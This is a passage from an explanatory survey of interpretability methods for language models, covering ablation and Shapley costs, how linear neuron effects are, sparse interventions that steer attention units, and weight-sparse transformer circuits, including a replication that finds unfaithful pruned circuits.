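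With 1,000 random orders, the Mixtral analysis took almost nine days on one GPU. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,792 times as many MLP neurons as Mixtral has experts, so the same analysis would take about 44 years if each run took as long. This makes the analysis impractical for a large model's neurons unless researchers group them or first narrow them down with a score that takes less compute.

The baseline problem described in the first section is more severe for the Shapley value. Its calculation switches units on in random order, so on average half of the other units are still off when a given unit is added. Much of the unit's value therefore reflects how it behaves in a badly damaged network, in states that never arose in training.

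Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, had already questioned single ablation in small image networks. They compared how strongly each neuron activated, how selectively it activated, and how removing it affected accuracy on each class of image. They defined selectivity as

(average on the preferred class − average on the others) / (average on the preferred class + average on the others).

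To compare the measures, Meyes and colleagues drew maps in which neurons with similar activations lie close together, then coloured the neurons by each measure in turn. Different groups of neurons stood out each time. They conclude that neither a neuron's activation nor the effect of removing it is enough by itself to show how important the neuron is.

The evidence for this is fairly thin, since it consists mainly of comparing maps by eye, with no independent measure of importance for judging which map was right. The measures could differ simply because they capture different things. The researchers rightly note that if removing a neuron does damage, the neuron may be important in itself or may just lie on an important path through the network. The networks were also fairly robust when the researchers removed small shares of a layer at random, so if removing a neuron seems harmless, other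 neurons may be able to do its work.

### How straight a neuron's effect is

Gradient scores rely on the output changing linearly with a neuron's activation. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested this on MLP neurons in nine language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Using factual questions that the models answered correctly, they shifted the activation of one randomly chosen neuron at a time in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the right answer. They counted a neuron as linear if the shift and the change in probability had an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In the six models they examined most closely, 88–97% of neurons met this criterion.

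They call the slope of the best-fitting line the neuron empirical gradient. If most effects are this close to linear, the ordinary gradient should give the same slope from a single backward pass, and activation times gradient should approximate the effect of ablating one neuron. Zhang and Wang's finding that a curvature correction hardly helps for neurons read after the nonlinear function also suggests that these effects are close to linear.

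The ordinary gradient had nearly the right size, with a correlation of 0.961, but it often had the wrong sign. Zhao and colleagues correct it by reversing the sign whenever the neuron's activation is negative. The sign mismatch is puzzling, since the slope of a nearly straight line should match the gradient in sign as well as size. The experiment may have counted a shift away from zero as positive, even for negative activations. If so, the gradient's sign was already correct, and scores based on it need no correction.

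Some clearly curved relationships also pass the 0.95 threshold. For example, if the output is (d + 2)², where d is the shift in activation, its correlation with d is 0.97 between −2 and 2. The gradient at d = 0 is 4, so the predicted fall in output when the activation drops by 2 is 8, but the actual fall is 4. Zhao and colleagues also chose neurons at random, so most of those they tested probably had small effects. Small effects are more likely to look linear because they move the output along only a short stretch of its curve. The neurons with the highest scores could behave differently.

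Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, studied high-scoring units and found much less regular effects. Their units were single components of attention heads' outputs, not MLP neurons. They wanted to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word from English to French, without showing it any examples. For each unit, they took the average difference in activation between prompts with ten solved examples and prompts with none. They estimated the effect of adding that difference as in attribution patching, but with a gradient that follows rules like those of RelP.

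In Llama 3.2 3B, Ernst and colleagues sampled units from the 16 with the highest expected effects on the translation task and changed them one at a time and in pairs. Changing some units lowered the logit of the right answer even though the score predicted a rise. The logit responded nonlinearly to the size of the change, and the best strength differed from unit to unit. The effect of changing one unit also depended on how far the researchers had shifted another unit in a different layer. A July 2026 summary of the work describes the nonlinear effects as "substantial", though the researchers illustrate them with a few units on one task.

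They therefore use the gradient scores only as a starting point. An optimisation procedure then takes up to 50 steps, recomputing the effects after each one and adjusting both the set of units and the strength of each change. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing between 1 and 64 units, less than 0.1% of the attention-head units, was usually enough to make the model do the task.

The two studies are compatible. Zhao and colleagues made limited changes to random MLP neurons, while Ernst and colleagues picked attention units with large effects and changed them enough to switch a model to a new task. Zhao and colleagues also found that effects became less predictable as they changed more neurons or made larger shifts, although the correlation was still at least 0.7 for groups of 4,096 neurons with shifts of up to 0.5.

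The linear result supports the most common use of gradient scores, which is to estimate what one neuron contributes when its baseline is not far from its actual activation. The nonlinear result shows that scores at the top of the ranking can be wrong, even in sign, and that adding up scores can give a wrong prediction of what a group of neurons does. Separate scores leave out interactions between neurons, however accurate each score is, so researchers who want to know what a set of neurons contributes have to ablate the set.

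### Circuits that are easy to read but wrong

Interactions would be easier to trace in a network with fewer connections. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train such a network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to very few others.

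The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, and the prompts differ only in the opening mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every unit an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few units as possible, rather than using attribution scores. Units that were off stayed at their average activation over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

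The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The smaller circuits did the tasks by themselves, and removing them from the full model badly hurt its performance, so they passed tests of both faithfulness and completeness.

Some circuits were also simple enough to understand completely. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

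In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In the circuit the researchers found, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists on the model with nothing removed, and it started to get them wrong. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss, because the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit and had not used it to find the circuit.

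In February 2026, however, a researcher repeated the method on models trained on simple English stories and found that it can produce small, readable circuits that do not match what the full model does. In one test, the model was given a nonsense task: continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 units. A low loss with few units therefore does not prove that the model had learned the task.

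Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him" because it refers to Leo. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. In such sentences, a circuit can find the answer from the first name, or it can take a shortcut and choose the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Many of the circuits that reached the target loss gave the right pronoun a probability near zero because they did rely on it.

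Individual units could also change roles. One activated for women's names in the pruned model and for men's names in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that originally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence once the other units were removed. Descriptions of these units based on the pruned circuits would have been wrong about the original model.

These results do not show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong, because the replication used different models and tasks and set removed units to zero. Using zero gave smaller circuits than using average values, but it may also have made them less faithful. The main problem is that a search over thousands of units, optimized only for low loss and a small circuit, can find removals whose side effects happen to cancel out. This is less likely with attribution scores, which rank units by their estimated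 effects in the full model and don't involve searching for a combination that gives the right answer.

One proposed remedy is to remove subsets of the units outside the circuit, chosen at random or even picked to make the circuit fail, instead of removing all of those units at once. If a circuit gives the right answer only because certain side effects cancel, it should fail when some of the units responsible are put back.
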